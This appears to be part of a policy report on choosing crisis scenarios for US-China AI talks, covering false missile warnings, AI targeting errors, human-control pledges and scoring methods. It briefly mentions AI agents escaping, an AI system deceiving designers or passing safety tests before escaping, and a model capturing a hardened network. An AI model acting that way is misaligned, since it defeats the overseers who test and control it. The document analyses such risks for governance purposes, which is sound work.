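In the hospital scenario, the two governments had most of a week to find out that an attack was an accident, but an error in a military AI system could leave them only minutes. Two such errors need separate scenarios, because different people would have to deal with each and the presidents' promises about human control apply to them differently.

### Two scenarios

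In one scenario, an AI warning system reports a missile attack that isn't happening.

> American and Chinese forces are already on alert over a dispute at sea when an American early-warning system reports 200 missiles rising from western China. AI software has combined satellite and radar signals and rates an attack as 97 percent certain. In fact, someone has connected the software to data from a training exercise. The president has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch America's land-based missiles before Chinese warheads could destroy them, and all his advisers' information comes from the same software. Chinese leaders see American bombers taking off and must decide whether the United States is about to strike first.

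In the other, AI tools make two mistakes during a confrontation near Taiwan.

> Chinese ships are stopping cargo vessels bound for Taiwan, and American warships are following them. An AI tool on a Chinese frigate misidentifies an American helicopter as an attack drone. The officer on watch has 40 seconds to decide and approves the shot, which kills the crew of four. At the American headquarters, an AI planning tool recommends destroying the command post that directed the frigate. Its data doesn't show that the post also passes orders to Chinese nuclear missile units.

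In the false-warning scenario, the US president has a few minutes to choose between launching, waiting and calling Beijing. In the scenario of a shooting near Taiwan, the governments have hours. Beijing must decide whether to admit a mistake before it has finished investigating, and Washington must decide whether to believe the admission and what, if anything, to hit in return. Drafters should also write each scenario with the countries reversed, as with the escaped agents.

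### What an AI might have advised in the Cold War

The false warning has a close precedent from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working American nuclear command computer and set off a false alarm. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape's data for a real attack. A realistic tape contains every signal that an attack would produce, so only someone who could look beyond the sensor data could recognise the mistake.

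Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* examines what an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have advised in three other crises.

| Crisis | What the AI might have advised | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Air strikes on the Soviet missiles before they were ready to fire | President Kennedy chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy, although almost all his advisers wanted air strikes |
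| Soviet false alarm, September 1983 | Retaliation for five incoming American missiles, which were really sunlight reflected from clouds | Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, and did not recommend retaliation |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | At least a nuclear alert, after Soviet forces had readied real warheads in response to a NATO exercise | Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised his superiors not to do the same |

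Nobody can test these guesses, and the choice of cases favours human judgment because, with no nuclear war, every close call on record ended with somebody holding back. Most of Kennedy's advisers gave the advice that the essay predicts a machine would give. Petrov's reasoning would be easy to write into software now that it is well known, which is why the false-warning scenario has 200 missiles instead of five. Brookings accepts that a very good AI system might have recommended restraint, and that AI can serve as a check on human thinking.

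The cases better support the narrower point that, in each one, someone had a doubt that doctrine did not allow for and was free to act on it. An officer who sees only a machine's conclusion has fewer grounds for doubt.

Tests of current models give some further reason for concern. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the crises simulated in a King's College London study. It argues that such studies are a distraction because no government is likely to let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

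That objection is weaker against research by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, because it concerns conventional crises. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that they used 66,473 data points to compare how readily different models recommend escalation, and found worrying patterns in several. The planning tool in the Taiwan scenario only gives advice, a role armed forces already assign to AI.

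### What the 2024 statement covers

Biden and Xi's agreement in Lima consists of one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It affirms the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and doesn't mention AI. According to Lin, the Chinese version refers to human control "instead of AI". The next sentence in the American readout calls for both countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" but gives no examples.

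The statement rules out a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it does not cover the steps that lead up to a launch. Lin describes a chain of command in which AI does everything from processing the satellite data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. This chain would comply with the statement because a human still makes the decision, but the leader has no other information to base that decision on. People also tend to defer too much to computers, which psychologists call automation bias. If the president in the false-warning scenario approved a launch, the United States would start a nuclear war by mistake without breaking its commitment.

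The United States had already made a broader commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. This arguably includes early warning, though Lin thinks the scope of such commitments is unclear. Earlier in 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul pledged to keep humans in control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not join them, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Beijing may have objected to another part of the text, but American negotiators can't assume that it has accepted limits on anything except the final decision.

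Washington has not worked out the details for its own forces either. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together 30 specialists in AI and nuclear policy. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records their view that AI was already part of early warning and signals processing. In the American system this was mostly older software that follows rules written by programmers. The participants knew of no agreed American guidance for judging proposals to add more AI. An American law calls for a human in the loop, as AI Frontiers notes, but it does not settle how to judge those proposals.

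#### The unofficial talks behind it

Brookings credits the 2024 statement to five years of discussion in its Track II dialogue with Tsinghua. The two teams' glossary of AI terms came out in August 2024, three months before the Lima meeting, according to a Brookings event recording (2025).

Brookings is describing its own success, and other work contributed. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) attributes the statement to "a year of grinding diplomacy" between the governments. The unofficial talks probably made the statement easier to write, but they took five years, which is a long time for a promise that both leaders may have been willing to make from the start.

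Chinese participants now want to build on it. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then extend it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic because AI may also have benefits there. He would deepen agreement on principles before attempting substantive military talks.

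### What Bessent reported after Shenzhen

The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 goes beyond nuclear weapons, but it is much harder to pin down. Neither government has released a written text, as Voice of America reported that month, so outsiders have only Bessent's remarks on television. AsiaOne quotes three versions of the agreement:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
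- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision, while the others cover only major ones. "Major" could refer to an action's size or its consequences. A single missile fired at a helicopter is a small action, but it could start a war between two nuclear powers. If "major" refers to size, the agreement would not cover that missile launch, the most dangerous moment in the Taiwan scenario.

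The term "autonomous" is no clearer. According to Breaking Defense, China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. Hardly any weapon that a military might want would meet that definition. It isn't known whether Xi had it in mind.

"Involved" could mean at least four things, and the frigate's officer would satisfy three of them.

| What "involved" could mean | Did the frigate's shot comply? |
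|---|---|
| A person switched the system on | Yes |
| A person was watching and could have stopped it | Yes |
| A person approved this particular shot | Yes |
| A person checked the target with evidence from outside the system | No |

Specialists say that a person who must approve each action is "in the loop", and that one who only supervises is "on the loop". *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, contains Sisson's method for ranking military AI crises and replies from three other participants. Sun, one of the three, complains that many systems described as having people "in the loop" or "on the loop" give them only a symbolic role, with little chance to intervene. He thinks a government should have to show that its human control is genuine.

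Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, proposes a clearer rule in his reply to Sisson. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons during peacetime and routine encounters, such as when one navy shadows another. This replaces "major" with "any", but only where American and Chinese forces regularly meet. The rule would forbid a frigate to fire automatically, but it would not have saved the helicopter, because the officer authorised the shot.

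Neither country has accepted a more detailed international text that could fill these gaps. Both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a 2026 summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### The strike on the school at Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, suggests that human approval can be a weak safeguard in practice. American forces used Palantir's Maven system, which collected and analysed data from many sources and recommended possible operations, according to South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be on agenda*. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

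People still dispute what part AI played. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

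If Amodei is right about the final decision, human approval failed whichever account is true, because nobody caught the mistake, whether it was a bad choice by the software or out-of-date intelligence. An agreement requiring a human to be "involved" would have permitted the strike in either case.

Speed is one plausible reason people miss such errors. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, relays a report that an operator using Maven can approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Press accounts describe operators agreeing with the software in rapid succession. Ford, a former State Department arms control official, says he can't judge these accounts from outside and the operators may have become better at their work. The figures also don't show how long anyone spent on the school.

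The strike is weak evidence against requiring human approval, since nobody knows how many bad recommendations people rejected that day. Armed forces also hit the wrong buildings because of old intelligence long before they had AI. But the strike does suggest that a better rule would specify what the person must check before approving a strike, such as a recent image of the target and a second source that did not pass through the same software.

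The Minab strike would be a poor subject for the opening talks. American officials are unlikely to discuss it while their findings are unpublished, and Chinese officials could easily use the session to accuse the United States. The hypothetical helicopter case lets both delegations discuss the same kind of failure without having to defend a real incident.

### Whether anyone can check a limit

A treaty limiting AI in nuclear command would go further, but Lin thinks it would be impossible to verify. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI development takes place indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. To learn what a computer does, inspectors would have to see the code it is running, and a determined government could easily disguise that code's purpose.

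Kahl reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He describes a "double-distinguishability problem", in which outsiders struggle to tell military AI software from civilian software, and also to tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspections thorough enough to make these distinctions would again raise the problem of leaks.

#### Reasons for restraint that need no checking

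AI Frontiers argues that governments would keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons even without an agreement. If so, a promise to do this needs no verification. Elected leaders are reluctant to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish one who tried. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary, can order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI projects that the Chinese military had publicly requested found none concerned with nuclear decisions, though the military might well keep such a project secret.

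The promise therefore reflects a harmony of interest. Ford largely agrees, which is why he thinks Biden and Xi picked "low-hanging fruit". His one counterexample is Perimeter, a Soviet system apparently designed to launch the country's remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear strikes and the system lost contact with the military leadership. As far as he knows, Russia still has it. He also sees some logic in letting machines choose and attack targets after an all-out nuclear war has begun, when speed may matter more than judgement.

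#### Where self-interest gives less protection

Self-interest protects much less against errors in warning and targeting. A military that identifies targets faster than its enemy has an advantage, so rivals would face a prisoner's dilemma over limiting the AI tools that speed up targeting.

Ford worries more about AI in conventional war than in nuclear command. Commanders in a war between nuclear powers are trying to win the battle and to keep it from turning nuclear, and the two aims can conflict. Destroying a command post may help win the battle, but if the post also controls nuclear weapons, the enemy may expect to lose those weapons and use them first. An AI tool trained to win battles could recommend many such strikes faster than anyone can consider how the enemy will interpret them.

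Ford doubts China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, citing 2004 guidance to China's missile forces that allowed for "nuclear coercion" if a conventional war was going extremely badly. Even if the promise is sincere, Chinese commanders could mistake a conventional strike on the command post for the start of a nuclear attack. For a similar reason, Brookings wants the ban on AI starting a nuclear war to include conventional strikes on nuclear weapons. Extending the ban to shared command posts would be harder because Beijing would have to identify them.

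#### What governments can do without verification

Since Lin expects no useful treaty, he recommends that each country restrain itself. He considers an AI application less risky if mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the results and someone can compare them with known facts. It also helps if the rest of the system can work without the AI, or if someone can limit the damage when it fails. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on these tests. An AI system that confirms an attack does badly, because the consequences of a mistake are enormous, people have only minutes to review the result and they may have no certain evidence of an attack until something explodes.

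There are also arguments for using more AI. Ford points out that a president facing a nuclear warning has only a few prepared options and almost no time to change them. A well-designed tool could show the president, for example, how many civilians a different strike would kill. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also thought AI might give leaders more time to decide, but warned that faster analysis could encourage faster decisions and leave them with less time than before.

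They also warned that a government might assume the worst about a rival and believe it had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. The United States and China could reduce that fear by describing the procedures they already follow. Washington might explain, for instance, that software alone can't raise the alert level of its nuclear forces. Beijing could not verify this, but Chinese officers could ask how the procedure works and judge whether the answers made sense.

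Kahl lists several other measures, some of which the other side could observe. Each government could give notice of exercises with drone swarms and share safety lessons afterwards. The two could agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text message in a crisis is not an AI-made fake. He would also expand the 2024 statement to include a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. This promise would be difficult to check, but it addresses a real danger, because a government that wrongly believed its command system was under attack might use its weapons before it lost control of them.

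### Which error to discuss first

Sisson offers three ways to rank possible crises, and they don't agree about these two scenarios.

| Method | Which error ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Probability multiplied by seriousness | Unknown, because nobody can estimate the probabilities |
| Number of foreseeable ways it could happen | Probably the error near Taiwan, since ships and aircraft meet often |
| How soon the technology will be ready | The error near Taiwan, since armed forces already use AI to find targets |

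Governments can also rank crises by the harm they would do to civilians. That puts the false warning first, because it could lead directly to nuclear war. Sun favours a mix of methods that would prioritise technology close to deployment while monitoring newer systems.

Sisson doubts the value of starting from events, real or imagined, and designed her method to direct attention to concepts and values instead. Her concern is reasonable, since officials who rehearse one story may learn little about other crises. But an admiral can't decide whether to fire back based on a category such as "unauthorised disruption of function". Sisson also divides every crisis into an initiation, an action, an effect and a response. Drafters could use these four phases to find gaps in a scenario, such as a detailed account of the error that omits the response. Sun suggests contested maritime zones as a subject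 for joint exercises.

The seven criteria also give a mixed result.

| Criterion | False missile warning | Error near Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Yes: false alarms have happened, and AI already assists early warning | Yes: AI already recommends targets in war |
| Catastrophic | Yes | Only if the fighting spreads |
| Shared | Yes | Partly: both want to avoid an accidental war, but each wants faster weapons |
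| Safe to discuss | In outline, without details of sensors or launch procedures | In outline, without details of targeting tools or orders to fire |
| Deliverable | Yes, with officials who control nuclear forces | Yes, with naval and air force officers |
| Observable | Hardly at all | Partly: notices of exercises and conduct at sea |
| Separable | Yes | From chips, but not from the dispute over Taiwan |

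The main obstacle is that either scenario would need military delegates in place of the treasury and trade officials who handled AI in September. The governments agreed that month to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, which may be a better place for the Taiwan scenario. Moving the encounter to an unnamed strait would help keep Taiwan's status out of the discussion without changing what the officer on the frigate has to decide.

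A direct line between the governments would also be much more useful in one scenario than in the other. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, the scholar Qi Haotian suggests a channel for the narrow task of establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, fake or spreading. Officials would exchange a few facts, such as when it happened, how confident they are about who caused it and what they have done to contain it, and leave blame for later. After the helicopter crash, Beijing could use this channel to report that the frigate had misidentified its target and that the navy had switched off the tool on its other ships.

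During a false warning of a Chinese launch, Beijing could only deny having launched anything, as it probably would if the launch were real. The president would do better to ask an officer who can read the radar without the AI software than to ask Beijing, and Washington can make sure such an officer is available without negotiating.

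## Choosing the set

Five scenarios remain: the biological attack, the attack on hospitals, the escaped agents, the false missile warning and the shooting near Taiwan. Two delegations can't work through all five properly in a day. Expert opinion, published lists and scoring can help them choose, but each method has its own bias.

### Kimmel's survey

Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials and six people from Track II talks or AI safety work on the same 12 topics. The officials had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. He took topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) and from news coverage of the planned dialogue.

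Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance of progress) and on value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

The former officials thought that nuclear risk and closing security holes in open-source software were both feasible topics. Kimmel has a reservation about the software topic because he thinks closing the holes would require close cooperation, though a statement of principles might help.

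When he combined feasibility with value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks the three topics other than nuclear risk did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. These three also overlap a good deal, since a terrorist group that used a model to make a virus would fall under all of them. The four leading topics therefore cover little more than two dangers. Only nuclear risk was both a leading topic on the combined measure and one of the two topics the former officials considered feasible.

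The Track II and safety group was more hopeful about progress and also considered the topics more urgent. The former officials have watched agreements with China fail, which makes them better judges of feasibility. But their experience comes from dialogues on other subjects, most of which took place before AI agents had broken into any computer systems. The safety specialists probably know more about how dangerous each topic is. Negotiators could reasonably rely on the former officials' estimates of feasibility and the safety specialists' estimates of value.

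The exact scores mean little because the survey included so few people, all reached through Kimmel's own contacts. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3. The survey also contains no official Chinese view, so its feasibility scores reflect what people outside the Chinese government expect Beijing to accept.

### Published short lists

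Some of the published lists have Chinese authors. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva session, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought scientists and governance experts together in Beijing, where they set out five red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement has 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

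The table lists their red lines alongside the three risks on MacCarthy and Schonander's short list and the red lines that Paul Triolo hopes the two governments will define. It also includes the high-risk issues that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University named in May, as summarised in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

| Danger | MacCarthy and Schonander | Triolo | Scientists in Beijing | Cai |
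|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Models that help attackers | AI-enabled cyber operations | Attacks that an AI system carries out by itself | Cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Biosecurity | Help with designing such weapons | Not named |
| Loss of control | Not named as a risk | Not named | Self-copying, self-improvement and power seeking | Loss of control in autonomous systems |
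| Failures in critical infrastructure | Mistaken advice and defective code | Not named | Not named | Protection of infrastructure |
| Military escalation | Not named | Autonomous military escalation | Not named | Red lines in nuclear command |
| Other | None | Model theft; use by non-state actors | Deceiving designers or regulators | None |

Cyberattacks appear on all four lists and weapons of mass destruction on three. Loss of control, infrastructure failures and military escalation appear on two each. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) gives a longer list from a wider meeting of experts. That list includes all five dangers and adds manipulation, children's safety, human rights and justice, although the participants did not all endorse every item.

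The lists are not independent evidence. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo, and many experts in this field attend the same meetings, so a danger may appear on several lists partly because it is familiar.

The lists also contain different proposals under the same heading. On cyberattacks, MacCarthy and Schonander want engineers to compare how they test models, while Triolo wants governments to agree on limits. The scientists wanted no AI system to be *able* to carry out seriously damaging attacks by itself. Some models seem able to do this already, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's capture of the AI Security Institute's hardened network, so officials who copied the scientists' wording would be promising to prevent something that has probably happened.

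The scientists' red line on deception forbids a system from consistently misleading people about whether it could cross the other four lines. Drafters could use such deception as a complication in several scenarios, for example by having the agents pass every safety test before they escape.

### A scoring example

The delegations could also score the candidates on the seven criteria. The example below adds a scenario they would probably reject, a fake video of a national leader taking a bribe. A score of 4 means the scenario fully meets the criterion, 3 that it mostly does, 2 that it partly does and 1 that it does not.

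All the scores are illustrative. They are the judgements in the earlier tables expressed as numbers, and a careful reader could set most of them a point higher or lower.

| Illustrative scores | Foreseeable | Catastrophic | Shared | Safe to discuss | Deliverable | Observable | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Attack on hospitals | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
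| Escaped agents | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| False missile warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Shooting near Taiwan | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fake video | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The next table ranks the candidates three ways: by the sum of their scores, by the product of their scores, and by the sum after removing every candidate that fails a criterion.

| Illustrative results | Sum | Product | Sum, after dropping failures |
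|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video | 22 | 1,536 | Dropped: not catastrophic |
| Escaped agents | 21 | 1,728 | 21 |
| False missile warning | 21 | 1,024 | Dropped: not observable |
| Biological attack | 20 | 1,152 | 20 |
| Attack on hospitals | 19 | 864 | 19 |
| Shooting near Taiwan | 16 | 256 | 16 |

The fake video has the highest total score, although it would do the least harm. Four of the seven criteria concern how easy a danger is to discuss and act on, and even a harmless subject can score most of the points on those four.

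Multiplying penalises weak scores more heavily than adding does, because a drop from 2 to 1 takes one point off the sum but halves the product. Multiplying puts the escaped agents ahead of the fake video, but only because of an arbitrary choice of scale. If the same judgements were scored from 2 to 5 instead of from 1 to 4, the fake video would again come out ahead, by 15,000 to 14,400. The scores only indicate order, but multiplying them treats a 4 as exactly twice as good as a 2.

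Dropping the candidates that fail would rightly remove the fake video, but it would also remove the false missile warning. That scenario could kill more people than any other candidate, and it belongs to one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought feasible.

The rule works better if only some criteria can disqualify a scenario. A danger belongs on this agenda only if it is foreseeable, catastrophic and shared, and if officials can discuss it safely and act on it. Observability matters mainly when a government would gain by cheating. Neither government gains from letting faulty software start a nuclear war, so the false-warning scenario can stay even if compliance is hard to observe.

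#### Changing one score

The false warning's observability score is the easiest to dispute. Neither country can inspect the other's warning computers, but their officers could at least question each other about procedures. If that is worth a 2 instead of a 1, the scenario's sum rises to 22 and its product doubles to 2,048. It would then rank first among the scenarios that pass the strict rule, instead of being eliminated by it.

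People also disagree about how much Beijing cares about non-state actors. Chris McGuire argued in May that the Chinese government's AI priorities come mainly from fear of falling further behind the United States rather than fear of such groups, as Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) reports. If the delegations therefore cut the biological attack's "shared" score from 4 to 2, its sum would fall to 18, below that of the attack on hospitals. The hospital attack would then replace the biological attack if the agenda had room for only two civilian scenarios.

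But McGuire's argument applies to hackers as well as terrorists. If both scenarios lose a point, the biological attack still leads by 19 to 18. He is also describing what Beijing worries about most, and a government that worries most about falling behind can still badly want to prevent a pandemic. A score of 4 for the biological attack is therefore defensible.

An extra point for deliverability would still leave the Taiwan scenario last. Someone might add that point after Shenzhen, since AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Once the fake video scenario is excluded, the escaped agents scenario stays in the top two under all these changes.

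The totals are too fragile to determine the choice by themselves. The two delegations would learn more by scoring the candidates separately and comparing the results. If the Americans gave a scenario 4 for "shared" and the Chinese gave it 1, they would have a specific disagreement to discuss before choosing the set.

### Why the best set may leave out a high scorer

The scores rate each scenario separately, but delegations have to choose a set. If officials would rehearse the same decisions in two good scenarios, the second adds little. The table lists the main responses officials would discuss for each scenario.

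| Response | Biological attack | Hospitals | Escaped agents | False warning | Near Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the source of a cyberattack and stop it | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Warn the other side about flawed software | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Set rules for testing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Keep dangerous DNA from suspicious buyers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
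| Check an AI system's conclusion against other evidence | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Admit a military mistake quickly | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The escaped agents and the attack on hospitals together cover three of the six responses. Replacing the hospital attack with the biological attack raises that to four. An emergency line is another example of one response that serves several events. Kyle Chan proposes one in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, partly because a criminal or terrorist group might make its attack seem to come from the other country. Officials would use the same line to ask about an escaped agent.

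Drafters could keep the hospital scenario as an alternative ending to the escape scenario, in which the gang turns out to be the culprit. In both scenarios, hospital computers fail and nobody knows at first who is responsible. The decisions would differ only once investigators found out, because police can arrest a gang, whereas a developer has to stop its agents and hand over records.

By the same measure, the shooting near Taiwan would add more to the set than the false warning, despite scoring last, because it covers two responses instead of one. It is also harder to discuss, because both armed forces want faster targeting and the talks could easily turn to Taiwan's status. Officers who haven't met to discuss AI before would do better to start with the false warning, where they can extend a sentence in the 2024 statement, and discuss the shooting next.

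#### Pairing an easy scenario with a hard one

An easy scenario can also keep the talks going long enough for officials to make progress on a hard one. A session on escaped AI agents may give ministers nothing to announce, because companies and security agencies will guard the details. The biological scenario offers modest but visible results, such as a published rule on DNA orders. Such results will make it easier for officials to justify another meeting, where they can discuss escaped agents again.

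Several experts recommend starting small for similar reasons. Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, wants cooperation to be "incremental and modular", so that each side can test its assumptions without much political exposure. Kimmel would begin with easy exchanges of information and work up to technical and political cooperation. The record offers little evidence that success on small matters leads governments to larger ones. Pairing an easy scenario with a hard one assumes only that a useful meeting makes the next one more likely. But the hard scenario has to be on the agenda from the first day, because officials who plan to reach it after finishing the easy one may never do so.

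The set should also include scenarios that are awkward for each country. The best-known escape came from an American company, while a group that wanted an open-weight model to help it make a virus might well choose a Chinese one. Each delegation will find it easier to question the other about one scenario if it has to answer for its own country in another.

### How many to choose

The published recommendations vary in how many topics they cover. Kimmel recommends a working group on one or two areas, MacCarthy and Schonander name three risks, and Triolo lists five red lines, as do the scientists.

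Limited meeting time is a good reason to choose few scenarios. The Geneva session lasted seven hours, which would allow 84 minutes for each of five scenarios. If interpreters translate each remark after the speaker finishes, interpretation takes about half of that, leaving each delegation roughly 21 minutes to speak per scenario. With two scenarios, each delegation has about 52 minutes per scenario, enough to answer questions as well as read out a position.

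Government capacity also limits how many scenarios the talks can cover, because each additional scenario involves more agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has institutions that combine the necessary skills and powers, including model testing, national security authority, industrial policy expertise and diplomatic coordination.

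The agenda needs more than one scenario. A scandal could make a single scenario impossible to discuss, and a country embarrassed by the scenario would have little reason to return to the talks.

Two scenarios for the civilian AI dialogue and one for military officials would fit these limits. Based on the illustrative scores and responses, the civilian dialogue would cover the escaped agents and the biological attack, while military officials would start with the false warning. They would take up the shooting near Taiwan after their first meeting. Different scores could produce a different set, but any set should have few scenarios, little repetition and at least one scenario that produces an early result.

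### Letting each side write its own list

If one government proposes the whole set, the other will look for the trap in it. The delegations can avoid this by drafting separately and starting with whatever appears on both lists. There is a precedent for drafting in parallel, since the Tsinghua and Brookings teams each published their own reports on AI terminology instead of negotiating every definition, according to Tsinghua CISS. Officials could do the same in a few weeks:

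1. They agree on the criteria, the threshold for a catastrophe and the length of the lists.
2. Each government writes its scenarios in its own language, with its own country as the source of the trouble in at least half of them.
3. They exchange lists on the same day, so that neither can tailor its list to the other's.
4. They match scenarios by the decisions involved, ignoring differences of plot.
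5. They discuss the matches first, and each side picks one unmatched scenario from the other's list for a later session.

Short lists may not overlap at all, while long ones can overlap without showing that the two sides share any priorities. Suppose there were 12 possible scenarios, as many as Kimmel had topics, and each government chose three at random. The lists would have no scenario in common about 38 percent of the time. With five choices each, that would fall to less than 3 percent, but chance alone would produce an average of about two matches. Governments don't choose at random, but the calculation illustrates both risks. Lists of four would be a reasonable compromise, with about a 14 percent chance of no match under the same assumptions.

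A match may not be obvious at first. If the American list has a Chinese agent disabling American hospitals and the Chinese list has an American agent disabling Chinese hospitals, both delegations should treat these as the same scenario.

Each list would reveal what that government fears. If this worries the two governments, they could give their lists to a person or third country they both trust, who would tell them only which scenarios matched. A cryptographic method called private set intersection does this automatically, showing two parties which entries they share and nothing else about each other's lists. But it works for exact matches, such as phone numbers, and a human reader would have to decide whether two scenarios involve the same decisions.

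#### What the lists might contain

American statements give a fair idea of Washington's list. Before the Beijing summit, Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as the two key risks, according to Townhall (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that, ahead of the September talks, American officials wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks.

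Beijing's list is harder to predict because, as Xiao points out, the government has not published a clear agenda. Chinese experts have been more specific. Besides Cai's list, the newsletter's May survey includes one from Sun Chenghao, who wanted the two countries to assess cross-border risks such as loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes. A Chinese commentator quoted by China Daily named cybercrime, attacks by non-state actors and threats to critical infrastructure. If official lists resembled these, the most likely matches would be a cyberattack, a terrorist attack and an escaped AI agent.

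Chinese officials might send a list of principles or grievances instead. The Townhall columnist, who met Communist Party advisers and the heads of AI laboratories, heard the same complaints in the same order: export controls, limits on renting computing power abroad, and American blacklists of Chinese companies. The conversation turned to managing risk only after that. A written request for events, each with an actor and a decision, would make it harder to send complaints instead. If Beijing still declined, the delegations could start from the experts' lists, which Chinese officials could discuss without having to defend them as policy.

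### Whether easy topics crowd out the gravest

Favoring feasible scenarios may keep officials busy with the easiest ones while the worst danger grows. The Center for American Progress wanted loss of control to be the main subject of the September talks. It asked the two governments to define which security threats would justify slowing AI development, set a date for a working group on the question, and have both presidents issue a joint statement about the danger.

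A hard subject may become much harder if officials put it off until next year. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy estimates that AI models' capability doubles every four months. This figure is very rough because capability has no agreed unit. At that rate, models would become about 2.8 times as capable in the six months between two sessions and eight times as capable in a year.

Kimmel also worries that both governments may want to hold talks without doing anything. They may need something to announce after a difficult summit, want to look responsible, or hope to delay binding rules. Easy topics serve all three purposes, and a government that gets its announcement may feel no need to go further.

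Some evidence suggests that talks can start with a hard subject. In April 2026, three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing, where they spoke to researchers, officials and people from industry about loss of control. They concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that there was a basis for structured dialogue on it. But they did not represent a government and were not asking China to give anything up. People who seek out such conversations are also probably more receptive than officials like those who dismissed the subject at Geneva.

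Starting with the most ambitious remedy would be riskier than starting with the gravest danger. Kimmel's example is Plan A, a proposed deal in which the US and China would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He warns that Beijing may see such deals as a covert way to contain its rise. A delegation that discussed the terms of a pause would appear to accept the idea, but it could discuss how an AI agent might escape without accepting a pause.

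The objection applies to any method that simply adds up scores, as the fake video showed. Delegations can guard against this by first checking whether a danger is serious enough to include, then using ease only to decide the order. They could also spend the first half of every session on the hardest scenario, since officials drop the last agenda item when they run late.

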